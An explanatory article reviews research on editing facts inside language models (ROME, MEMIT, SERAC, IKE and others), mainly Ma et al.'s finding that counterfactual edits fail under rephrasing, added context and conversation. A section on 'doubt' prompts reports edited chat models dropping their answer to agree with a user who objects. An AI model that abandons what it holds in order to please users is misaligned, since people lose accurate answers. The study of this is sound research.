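# Do knowledge edits in language models survive rephrasing and conversation? The study by Ma et al. (2024)

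## How knowledge edits work and how they are usually tested

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its knowledge lies in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. That knowledge can become outdated. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the answer to who is prime minister of the United Kingdom. Full retraining is expensive, and briefly training the model on only the corrected answer tends to make it overfit, so that it reproduces the sentence but fails on rewordings and gets worse on unrelated questions. Editing methods aim to avoid these faults while using little computation. Researchers have also proposed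 them for removing private data and toxic content.

An edit is of little use unless it holds when people talk to the model in their own words. In *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested this and found that many edits that pass the usual checks fail on reworded or longer prompts. Five of the seven authors worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. They released the paper in February 2024 and published it that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, as *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. Both titles appear in the literature and refer to the same paper.

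### Facts as triples, and the scope of an edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the old object $o$ with a new object $o'$, so that the model should now place the Space Needle in Paris, for instance. Many tests use edits that insert false facts, known as counterfactual edits, because if the new fact were true, the model might have produced it even without the edit, and a correct answer would not show that the edit had worked.

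Many sentences can express one triple. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) defined the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, its scope contains every rewording of the question, the question of which country Johnson governs, and a true-or-false question about Theresa May. An ideal edit changes the answer to every input in the scope and no others. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the boundary can be unclear. Ma and colleagues used a narrow scope that included only prompts directly expressing the subject and the relation, so failures within it are harder to excuse than failures on remote logical consequences.

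### Writing a fact into the weights: ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds the layers that store a fact and then rewrites the weights there. Both work on transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

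To find the right layers, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements. They then added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. With the noise still in place, they restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward networks and little from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model processes the last token of its name.

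They treated such a network as a key-value memory. Its first weight matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a key vector $k$. Its second matrix $W$ multiplies the key to give a value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the token's vector. One matrix can store many key-value pairs approximately. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only $W$, in one layer, so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a value that leads to "Paris".

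The procedure begins with the key. The vector at the last token of the subject varies with the words in front of it, so ROME places short random texts $x_j$ before the subject and averages the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Meng and colleagues described 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens. The implementation that Ma and colleagues describe uses 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten tokens long. In both versions, the editor samples only a few words of context.

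ROME then searches for the value, a vector $v_*$, by gradient descent with the model's weights frozen. Replacing the layer's output at the last subject token with $v_*$ should make the model answer $o'$ to the direct prompt, the short sentence that states the edit. ROME again puts the random prefixes before the prompt. A penalty term keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes the subject's location but not what kind of thing it is.

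The last step writes the pair into the matrix. Let $K$ and $V$ stand for all the keys and values that the layer already stores. ROME solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The constraint forces the new fact in exactly, while the quantity to minimise is the damage to everything else. The problem has a closed solution, and its effect on an arbitrary key $k$ is easy to read:

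$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

Here $C = KK^{T}$ summarises the existing keys. ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody can list those keys. For $k = k_*$ the fraction equals one and the edit produces the new value in full. For a key that has little in common with $k_*$ the fraction is close to zero and the old value stays almost unchanged. The edit therefore takes full effect only where the model computes a key close to the averaged one, which an unfamiliar context may prevent. The edit also works in only one direction. A model that now completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" needs a separate edit before it names the Space Needle as a landmark of Paris.

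ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with MEMIT, which replaces the hard constraint with a least-squares compromise:

$$W_1 = \arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat W k_i - m_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert \hat W k_i - m_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The $m_i$ are the values. The first sum runs over the $n$ pairs already in the layer and penalises any change to them. The second runs over the $u$ new facts and penalises any failure to store them. As in ROME, the statistics of the old keys come from a sample of text. The editor chooses a weighting factor that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a squared error in MEMIT.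 Even for a single fact with the same target, one MEMIT step changes the matrix in the same direction as ROME but by a somewhat smaller amount.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. It computes the desired vector at the last of these layers, measures the gap between that vector and the current one, and closes the gap layer by layer, starting from the lowest. Ma and colleagues used layers 4 to 8, so the update to layer 4 is meant to close a fifth of the gap, the update to layer 5 a quarter of what then remains, and the update to layer 8 all of the rest. ROME changed only layer 5. After 10,000 counterfactual edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and in 50.2% with ROME applied one fact at a time. ROME did better on paraphrases when there were few edits, which Meng and colleagues attribute to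 its hard constraint. Researchers still build on MEMIT. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), for example, starts from the same objective and the same division across layers.

### Four other methods

KN (knowledge neurons) also edits weights in the feed-forward networks, but changes fewer of them. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right answer and selected the few that mattered across several phrasings. They then subtracted the old object's word vector from those neurons' stored values and added a multiple of the new object's vector. Even in these original tests on BERT, an early language model, the new object became the top prediction in only 34.4% of cases.

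MEND starts with one step of ordinary training on the corrected answer, which gives a gradient, a proposed change to every weight. Mitchell and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks to turn that gradient into a more targeted change. The networks learn from example edits, with a reward for correct answers to paraphrases and a penalty for changed answers to unrelated inputs.

SERAC stores edits as text in an external memory and leaves the model itself unchanged. A scope classifier estimates how likely a new input is to fall within the scope of a stored edit. If the estimate is at least one half, a separate small model answers with the edit as part of its input; otherwise the original model answers. An edit can therefore affect an answer only if the classifier recognises that the question falls within its scope.

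*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023) introduced IKE, which puts the new fact into the prompt along with demonstrations. According to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some demonstrations state the new answer, some give it in response to a reworded question, and some show a similar fact that should not change. IKE doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit lasts only while this text is in the prompt.

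### The standard tests

Knowledge edits are tested against the same three requirements throughout the literature, though the names vary. The edited model should give the new answer to the direct prompt (efficacy, or reliability), give it to paraphrases of that prompt (generalization), and leave unrelated facts unchanged (specificity, or locality). *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) measured all three, as success rate, equivalence accuracy and retain accuracy. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses them to define a good edit.

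No single score is enough to judge an edit, as Meng and colleagues showed by applying plain fine-tuning to GPT-J. The fine-tuned model scored 100% on direct prompts and 96.6% on paraphrases, but only 10.3% on neighbouring subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning had in effect taught it to say the new word whenever the relation came up. ROME scored 99.9% on direct prompts, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbouring subjects (the unedited model scored 83.0% on these), so by these measures knowledge editing looked nearly solved.

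Those figures come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 counterfactual edits. Meng and colleagues built it to provide harder cases than older benchmarks, which often proposed answers that the model already rated as probable. The other common dataset is zsRE, a collection of factual questions, each with a reworded version. It tests specificity on randomly chosen facts. Meng and colleagues found that this test detects little damage, because an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes in facts about closely related subjects.

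CounterFact also has weaknesses. Its main scores count an edit as a success if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, such as Paris over Seattle, even if a third word is more likely than both and the model would never write "Paris". Ma and colleagues counted a success only when the new object appeared in the text that the model generated. The paraphrases are also mild. For an edit that changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian, the direct prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The equivalent prompt, which is the benchmark's own paraphrase, starts with an unrelated sentence about a building and continues with "Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in". It still states the subject and relation explicitly and leaves the answer for the end, a form few people use when they ask a chatbot a question.

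### What Ma and colleagues set out to test

Their interest was in what they call communicative AI, models that play a human-like part in a conversation of several turns. They posed three research questions:

1. Does an edited model behave consistently in a realistic conversation?
2. How far does rewording a prompt lead the model away from the edited fact?
3. Which features of a fact, such as how well known it is, go together with the success and robustness of an edit?

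To answer these questions, Ma et al. edited the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For the second question, they used 2,000 test records each from CounterFact and zsRE. They tested all six methods on CounterFact with the smaller model, but only some of the methods on the other combinations of model and dataset. In a side experiment, they used MQuAKE-T, a set of real-world changes between April 2021 and April 2023, to check that the results did not depend on using false facts.

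The study covers only facts that fit the triple format. It leaves out opinions, values, codes of behaviour, ambiguous knowledge and questions that require several facts in a chain. *MQuAKE* (2023), the source of the real-world set, had already found that models edited with most methods recalled the edited facts almost perfectly but did much worse on chained questions than before the edit. The main experiments make one edit at a time, and only a small supplementary test makes 100 edits, using MEMIT. These are easy conditions for an editing method, since Ma and colleagues note that multiple edits bring additional risk. They added a set of rewritten prompts to the existing datasets, with the code to produce and score them, but did not present it as a new, named benchmark.

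## What chats and rewritten prompts did to the edits

### Fifty conversations with an edited model

A chat can approach an edited fact from many directions. Ma and colleagues assumed that, for every edited fact, the model stores at least one other fact whose surroundings overlap with the scope of the edit. They expected trouble in this overlap, where the model's stored information supports both the old answer and the new one, making its output hard to predict.

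Ma et al. tested how edits held up in conversation, using 50 counterfactual edits from MQuAKE that MEMIT had successfully installed in Llama-2-7B-chat, one edit per conversation. GPT-4 played the user for at most five rounds. They instructed it to open with a question that confirmed the edit, ask related questions whose answer was the edited subject, and then return to the edited fact, without giving away either answer. Human annotators read the dialogues and marked confusion about the edited fact and hallucination (invented content).

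In 38% of the dialogues, the model gave the new answer, later denied it, and went back to the old one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer but did not settle on either one. One edit changed the author of the novel *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins. When the conversation came to the book through Dawkins's profession, the model said that Dawkins is a biologist and then contradicted itself about who wrote *Misery*.

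The annotators found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the dialogues. In one output, the United Kingdom bordered China "across the Pacific Ocean". In 16%, the model described something real as fictional, such as calling the actress Ellie Kemper a character played by Elizabeth Banks. Ma and colleagues think that these hallucinations support a confused answer or help the model avoid giving one.

The published percentages do not quite add up. Subtracting the reversions and undecided cases leaves 40% of the 50 dialogues, but Ma and colleagues report that 36% showed no confusion, a difference of two dialogues. They also report that 8% showed neither confusion nor hallucination. This must mean four of all 50 dialogues, because 8% of the unconfused ones would not be a whole number.

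Two conversations make little difference given the uncertainty of so small a sample. With 19 reversions in 50 dialogues, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. GPT-4 was also looking for contradictions, which most users don't do. The worked example in its instructions changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and then suggests a question about "the king of basketball", which nearly gives away the old answer. The hallucination figure is the hardest to interpret, because Ma and colleagues give no matching rate for the unedited model, and a small chat model makes things up even without edits. The reversions are easier to attribute to the edit, since an unedited model would have had no reason to name Dawkins.

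### Rewriting the question

In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced free conversation with fixed prompts, each made up of a context and a query. They paired each of four contexts with each of three forms of query. One edit they tested this way changed the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian.

The *related context* is a passage of about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, with the old answer deleted. For the dictionary, it mentions 200 volumes, Tehran University Press and the compiler Ali-Akbar Dehkhoda, with a gap where "Persian" was. The *noisy context* puts an article on a random subject before that passage, in this case Manuel Roxas, a president of the Philippines. The *simulated dialogue* rewrites the Wikipedia material as a chat of four or five turns between a user and an assistant. The *noisy dialogue* adds a clip from MultiWOZ, a collection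 of task-oriented conversations, so the prompt opens with a search for a cheap hotel with free parking.

The query follows the context and can be the direct prompt or a pronoun version, "The language of it is", so the model must work out from the context what "it" refers to. The cloze prompt moves the answer into the middle of a longer sentence, which begins "The Dehkhoda Dictionary utilizes the ___ language as its primary mode of communication" and ends with a clause about the dictionary's many readers. A solved example about a guitarist precedes this sentence to show the format. Vicuna-33B, an open chat model, wrote the cloze sentences by expanding the original statement with the old answer still in it, and Ma and colleagues then blanked that answer out. The added words may therefore suit the old answer better than the new one, though in the dictionary's case they reveal little about the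 answer.

To measure accuracy, Ma and colleagues checked whether the first sentence of the output contained the new object, ignoring case, spaces and punctuation. To measure reversion, they looked for the old object, discarding anything after phrases such as "instead of" or "not". The table gives their accuracy and reversion results, in that order, as percentages for CounterFact on Llama-2-7B-chat.

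| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | IKE | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 99.9 / – | 99.9 / – | 99.7 / – | 100.0 / – |
| Equivalent | 74.7 / 2.2 | 78.2 / 2.0 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 97.9 / 9.8 |
| Cloze | 66.7 / 8.1 | 73.4 / 5.5 | 97.8 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 28.6 |
| Related context, direct | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 93.2 / 8.2 | 70.9 / 9.8 |
| Related context, cloze | 24.7 / 24.8 | 43.9 / 15.7 | 98.3 / 15.9 | 0.4 / 26.5 |
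| Related context, pronoun | 21.3 / 34.9 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 83.5 / 8.7 | 5.3 / 43.4 |
| Doubt | 16.9 / 40.7 | 24.2 / 33.9 | 1.3 / 49.3 | 9.0 / 40.8 |

ROME's success rate falls by a quarter on the benchmark's own paraphrases and by a third on cloze prompts. Adding a passage about the subject before the question lowers the rate to 55.7%, even when the question is worded exactly as it was for the edit. When the passage is combined with a cloze prompt or a pronoun, fewer than a quarter of the edits succeed. ROME's edit acts at the subject's name, which the pronoun replaces in the question but not in the passage.

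Most of these losses come from the wording of the question and the material about the subject. Putting an irrelevant article before the related passage lowers ROME's score on direct prompts by only four more points and MEMIT's by about one. Turning the passage into a chat makes almost no difference (56.7% for ROME and 81.6% for MEMIT). But none of the contexts consists of irrelevant text alone, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of text about the subject.

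Ma and colleagues describe the losses of ROME and MEMIT from changes of format, added context and dialogue as relatively moderate, and identify pronouns and doubt as the serious weaknesses. That is a fair description of MEMIT's losses as long as the question is direct. But it understates the losses of ROME, which drops 44 points when a single related passage is added, and it omits how badly both methods do when a prompt combines added context with a cloze.

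SERAC and IKE don't change the model's weights, and they fail in different cases from the methods that do. SERAC handles paraphrases almost perfectly but drops to 1.4% on cloze prompts. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its scope classifier, which misses the rewritten questions. IKE stays above 83% in every row of the table except the last, where it does worse than the other three methods. Ma and colleagues rate IKE the most robust method overall but warn that a user can undermine it by adding other text to the prompt.

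MEND and KN, the two methods missing from the table, had trouble even before any rewriting. MEND scored 55.6% on direct prompts and 9.6% on paraphrases, and KN scored only 2.3% on direct prompts. Because KN's edits mostly failed, its results roughly show how a model that still holds the old facts behaves. Given a related passage and a direct prompt, that model named the old object 50.8% of the time. A model can therefore lose an edit completely and still name the old object far less than 100% of the time. ROME's 26.3% on the same prompts is about half of what one might expect with no working edit.

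The two measures also overlap. IKE's accuracy and reversion on cloze prompts sum to 114.6%, so at least one output in seven must have contained both objects. Under the rule Ma and colleagues describe, a first sentence such as "It is Persian, not Russian" would count as a success for the edit, so some of the accuracies may be too high.

### A larger model and a second dataset

Edits to the 13-billion-parameter model were no more robust in context than edits to the 7-billion-parameter model. With a related passage, ROME scored 26.5% on cloze prompts, compared with 24.7% on the smaller model, and 19.5% on prompts with a pronoun, compared with 21.3%. MEMIT did worse on the larger model, scoring 55.4% in the noisy context with a direct prompt, compared with 79.9% on the smaller one.

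On zsRE, again with the 7B model, the related passage lowered scores even more. ROME fell to 20.9% and MEMIT to 40.3% with direct prompts, while IKE stayed at 93.9%. zsRE uses ordinary questions, so the weakness is not limited to CounterFact's sentence templates.

Edits survived doubt more often in the 13B model than in the 7B model. The survival rate was 44.8% compared with 16.9% for ROME, and 58.7% compared with 24.2% for MEMIT. The larger model did not do better in the other tests, which suggests that doubt does more than expose weak edits.

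### What the doubt prompts measure

Both doubt prompts begin with the edited statement, "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is Russian", and then object to it. In the first, the user says that this can't be right and that the answer is clearly "something else", then asks the model to rethink. In the second, the user claims to be sure that the language is Persian. The prompt then continues with a reply already written for the model: "Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion." The model generates its answer after this apology.

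A model that follows its instructions will fail either test, because the first rules out the new answer and the second supplies the old one along with the model's own agreement. One would expect any system that predicts text to continue with "Persian" after such an apology, whether or not the edit is intact.

IKE's result supports the same conclusion. Its accuracy drops from 97.8% on cloze prompts to 1.3% under doubt. IKE doesn't change the model's weights, so a flawed weight edit can't explain the drop. The edited fact and the user's objection are both in the prompt, and the model follows the objection.

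Ma and colleagues report one combined figure for both prompts, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall. Accuracy was much higher at 13B than at 7B, but reversion was no lower, at 42.9% for ROME and 39.1% for MEMIT. If each prompt accounts for half of the outputs, these rates are consistent with a model that mostly kept the new answer when merely challenged and mostly returned to the old one when the prompt already presented the old answer as correct, though confirming this would require separate scores for each prompt.

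The experiment also lacks a systematic comparison with unedited facts. The only check repeated the *Misery* conversation with the unedited model, which kept to the true author when the user objected. One conversation can't show how often Llama-2-7B-chat would abandon a correct answer under the same two prompts. If it did so half the time, much of the drop in scores when users express doubt would reflect a general tendency to agree with users. The low scores are still a practical problem, because people do argue with chatbots, but they are weak evidence that edits are less stable than the model's other knowledge.

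### When the context supports the old answer

The related passages raise a similar difficulty. Ma and colleagues removed the word "Persian" from the article on the Dehkhoda Dictionary but left in Tehran and the compiler's name, from which a reader who had never heard of the book would guess Persian. Because the edit is false, true information about the subject tends to count against it, and a model that answers "Persian" may be making a sensible inference from the passage. This is a failure for someone who wants to install a false fact, but most proposed uses of editing involve facts that have really changed.

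MQuAKE-T, the set of real updates, allows a partial check of whether context hurts false edits because it contradicts them. Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with these updates and again wrote cloze prompts and related contexts. ROME scored 84.4% with a related context and 37.0% on cloze prompts, whereas on CounterFact it scored 55.7% in context and 66.7% on cloze prompts. The CounterFact scores come from a different model, so the levels are hard to compare across the two datasets, but the change of order is what one would expect if contradiction hurts the false edits. Context may also inflate the scores for real updates. Ma and colleagues deleted only the old answer, so a recent Wikipedia article could state the new one outright, and a model could copy it without drawing on the edit.

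The cloze result doesn't have this problem, because no passage precedes the question and the new fact is true. Nearly two thirds of the answers still lack that fact. This is perhaps the best evidence among the results that an edit can be tied to the wording used to make it. SERAC's collapse on CounterFact's cloze prompts also supports this, though a classifier caused that failure.

### How the scoring changes the picture

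Ma and colleagues let the model write its answer freely and scored the text. Much of the earlier literature scored edits in a way that makes success easier, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much easier. In the usual procedure, called teacher forcing, the evaluator asks the model for one token at a time. If the edit should produce "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the evaluator asks for the first token, then feeds in the correct one, whatever the model produced, before asking for the next, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later tokens. The evaluator also stops at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for each matching token.

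In their more realistic procedure, a task instruction comes before the question, the model continues from its own output until it reaches a natural stopping point, and a second language model judges whether the answer is correct. On CounterFact with Llama-2-7B-chat, the model that Ma and colleagues used, this lowered ROME's success on the direct prompt from 99.6% to 83.6% and MEMIT's from 99.7% to 79.7%. FT-M, a fine-tuning method that Ma and colleagues had run as an extra baseline, fell from 100% to 86.7%. Under the same procedure, success on paraphrases was 42.0% for ROME, 46.0% for MEMIT and 42.6% for FT-M, so poor generalization is not confined to methods that first locate a fact and then rewrite it.

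Yang and colleagues also built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 items from popular question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct each model's wrong answers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with roughly 96% under the usual scoring.

Teacher forcing explains only part of the gap. In controlled tests on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% when the prompt included a task instruction. Letting the output run to its natural end, instead of cutting it at the length of the right answer, lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. Edited models often produced the right words and then repeated them or added something wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

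Ma and colleagues' scoring lies between the two procedures. They do not use teacher forcing or cut the output off at the length of the answer, but they ignore everything after the first sentence and accept the new object anywhere in that sentence. That may be why ROME scores 99.9% on direct prompts in their table but 83.6% in Yang and colleagues' study. Ma and colleagues' absolute figures probably overstate how well the edits work, so strict marking is a less likely explanation for the drops when prompts are reworded.

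Software bugs may also have caused some of the published losses. Ma and colleagues worked mainly with EasyEdit, an open library of editing methods. Its developers announced fixes to computational bugs in its ROME and MEMIT code on 19 November 2024, the same month the paper appeared at EMNLP. The usual implementation of ROME also computes its keys inconsistently. Yang and colleagues used a variant that corrects this, but they still found that most edits failed on paraphrases.

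They also tested what happens when edits accumulate, using more edits than the 100 in Ma and colleagues' supplementary MEMIT run. After 1,000 QAEdit corrections applied one after another to Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME's success rate under realistic scoring was 0.1% and MEMIT's was 0.2%. FT-M's was 53.1%, but the model it edited scored only 7.2% on unrelated questions whose answers should have stayed the same. MEMIT did best with all its edits in a single batch. Even so, in tests of MEMIT and FT-M on Llama-3-8B, success on 1,000 edits stayed below 30% at every batch size tested.

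## Why the old answer returns, and attempts to prevent it

### Popular facts are harder to overwrite

Some facts are harder to edit than others. Ma and colleagues examined whether this is related to a fact's popularity, which they measured in three ways for each CounterFact fact: the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, the number of links the subject has in the Wikidata knowledge graph, and the number of two-hop paths in that graph between the subject and the old object (paths that pass through one other entity). They grouped the facts by each measure and edited them with ROME and MEMIT.

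As popularity rose, success on the direct prompt stayed high and fell only slightly, but success on the benchmark's paraphrases fell much further. For the subjects with the most page views, paraphrase success was about 14 points below average with ROME and 11 with MEMIT. The gaps were 21 and 13 points for the subjects with the most links, and 9 and 7 points for the pairs with the most paths between them.

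Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how well the methods work. Many subjects in CounterFact and zsRE get between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, while common question-answering datasets have more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000. Often the model barely held the fact before editing. Without any edit, Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of CounterFact's direct prompts with the old answer, or 57.0% when the prompt included worked examples. In 16% of CounterFact records and 43% of zsRE records, the old answer was no more probable than the new one (an appendix to the same paper puts these shares at 15% and 36%). A model can't revert to an answer it never had, so reversion may well be more common for facts that people talk about.

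These correlations don't show that a strong memory makes an edit fail. Popular subjects differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as the kinds of relation they appear in. Even the link between popularity and recall is weak. Within most relation types the rank correlation is about 0.1 to 0.3, and in a few it is negative. A proper test would vary how well a model knows a fact while keeping the subject and relation comparable, for instance by training the model on some invented facts more often than on others.

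### The edit is a patch over the old fact

Evidence from inside the models gives a more direct account. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, argue that ROME and its relatives never delete the old fact. They considered an idealised layer that stores the new key-value pair without disturbing the others. When a paraphrase produces a slightly different key, that layer returns a mixture:

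$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i + \alpha_* v_*$$

The $v_i$ are the old values for the same fact, $v_*$ is the new one, and the weights $\alpha$ depend on how well the key matches each stored key. The old values remain after the edit, so the edit succeeds only if the contribution from $v_*$ is large enough to outweigh theirs.

How large it is depends on the quantity $\beta = k^{T}C^{-1}k_*$, which also appears in the numerator of ROME's update and measures the match between a key $k$ and the edited key $k_*$. For the edit to be robust, $\beta$ must stay above some minimum $\beta_{\min}$ for every way of mentioning the subject. For it to be specific, $\beta$ must stay below some maximum $\beta_{\max}$ for everything else. Yan and colleagues derived both limits and found that each is inversely proportional to the length of the new value:

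$$\beta_{\min} \propto \frac{1}{\lVert v_* \rVert}, \qquad \beta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{\lVert v_* \rVert}$$

An editor can make $v_*$ longer so that even a poorly matching key triggers the edit, but this also makes the edit affect more unrelated facts.

In Llama 2, the keys were neither stable across contexts nor specific to one subject. Rephrasing a subject's name or shuffling its tokens cut the normalised match from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text in front gave matches between 0.2 and 0.9. Some unrelated text also matched very well. For example, the key for Michael Jordan was close to the key for a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe". Yan and colleagues conclude that a key taken from the model's representations can't be both stable and specific.

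That conclusion is partly empirical. The limits come from a simplified model with a single attention layer between the edit and the output, and the measurements of rephrased names and contexts cover 100 facts. Yan and colleagues also report matches for rephrased subjects on a normalised scale but matches for unrelated text as raw scores, so readers can't tell how often unrelated text matches better than another name for the same subject.

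Their tests also separate the length of a context from its subject matter, which Ma and colleagues' contexts didn't allow. Length alone seems to do limited harm, since ROME still succeeded in 89.8% of cases with only unrelated text in front of the prompt. It succeeded in about 61% when the prompt used another name for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia".

### Words that bring the old answer back

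*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) investigates which words in a context bring back the old answer. In one example, an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. If the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" comes before the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for", the edited model goes back to Apple. Of all the words in the question, "iPhone" receives the most attention, the weight that determines how much an earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In the later layers, "Apple" gradually emerges as the answer.

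Park and colleagues turned this observation into a benchmark called CHED, based on 21,782 CounterFact edits. For each edit, they collected Wikidata entities directly linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and kept those that were rare in the collection and close in meaning. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each one. An edit succeeds only if the new answer appears within 50 tokens and the old one doesn't, a stricter rule than Ma and colleagues used.

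The table shows success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 edits per method. CoRE is a version of MEMIT that Park and colleagues designed to withstand context.

| Text before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Names the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
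| Word linked to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Word linked to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Word linked to the new answer | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

MEMIT's score falls by 18 points when a single related word is linked to the old answer, but by only 3 when the word is linked to the new one. Distinctive words lower the score most. When Park and colleagues chose common words linked to the old answer, such as "English", MEMIT still scored 88.0%. When they kept only the rare word and dropped the rest of the sentence, it scored 73.2%, almost the same as with the full sentence.

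The fall to 46.4% is harder to interpret because a model that has just seen the word "basketball" may give the new answer, soccer, and then mention basketball for some other reason. The test counts this as a failure. In a separate test that scored only the first ten tokens, MEMIT reached 86.5% after words linked to the old answer and 88.2% after random words. The choice of word made little difference there, so much of the loss in the main test may come from what the model writes after its first answer.

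When the same text appeared as a user message, the choice of words made a clear difference. MEMIT scored 73.9% with the linked words and 85.2% with random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users makes them attend too closely to whatever a user mentions. If so, edits are less likely to hold in ordinary chats than in the plain text that most benchmarks use.

Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but a word can be heavily weighted without causing the answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) intervened on the internal vectors of edited models. They found a causal link between the old answer's return and certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) in the later layers. Particular directions within these heads encode the original knowledge. ROME and MEMIT don't modify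 these heads, so the old answer can still reach the output through them.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edit can also be too broad. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. After one edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, they asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary prompts and for 69.4% of negated ones, where it is wrong.

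The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears because Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited model completes the negated prompts, and "English" is a sensible completion for someone whose mother language is French. The effect also varies more than their claim of total collapse on all four datasets suggests. On Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of ordinary ones.

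The reverse experiment is more convincing. Liu and colleagues edited a model with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then gave it the ordinary prompt. In 81.5% of cases, the model answered with the negated word, in this example "English". An unedited Llama 3 almost never gives these answers (1.3% in Park and colleagues' test), so the edits must be responsible.

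This is unsurprising because these models compute the vector for each token from only that token and the ones before it. The key at the end of "Darrieux" is identical whether "is" or "is not" comes next, so the edited layer returns the same value there. Only later processing can take the negation into account. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a shortcut from the name to the answer word, similar to the tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it.

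Ma et al. also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. They excluded facts that a model had answered "true" to both before and after the edit, and facts that it had answered neither "true" nor "false" to before the edit. The first exclusion removes only "true" answers, so it lowers the scores. After MEMIT was used to make the CounterFact edits, Llama 3 answered "true" in 64.6% of the remaining cases. Qwen did so in only 37.3%, although it gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct prompts.

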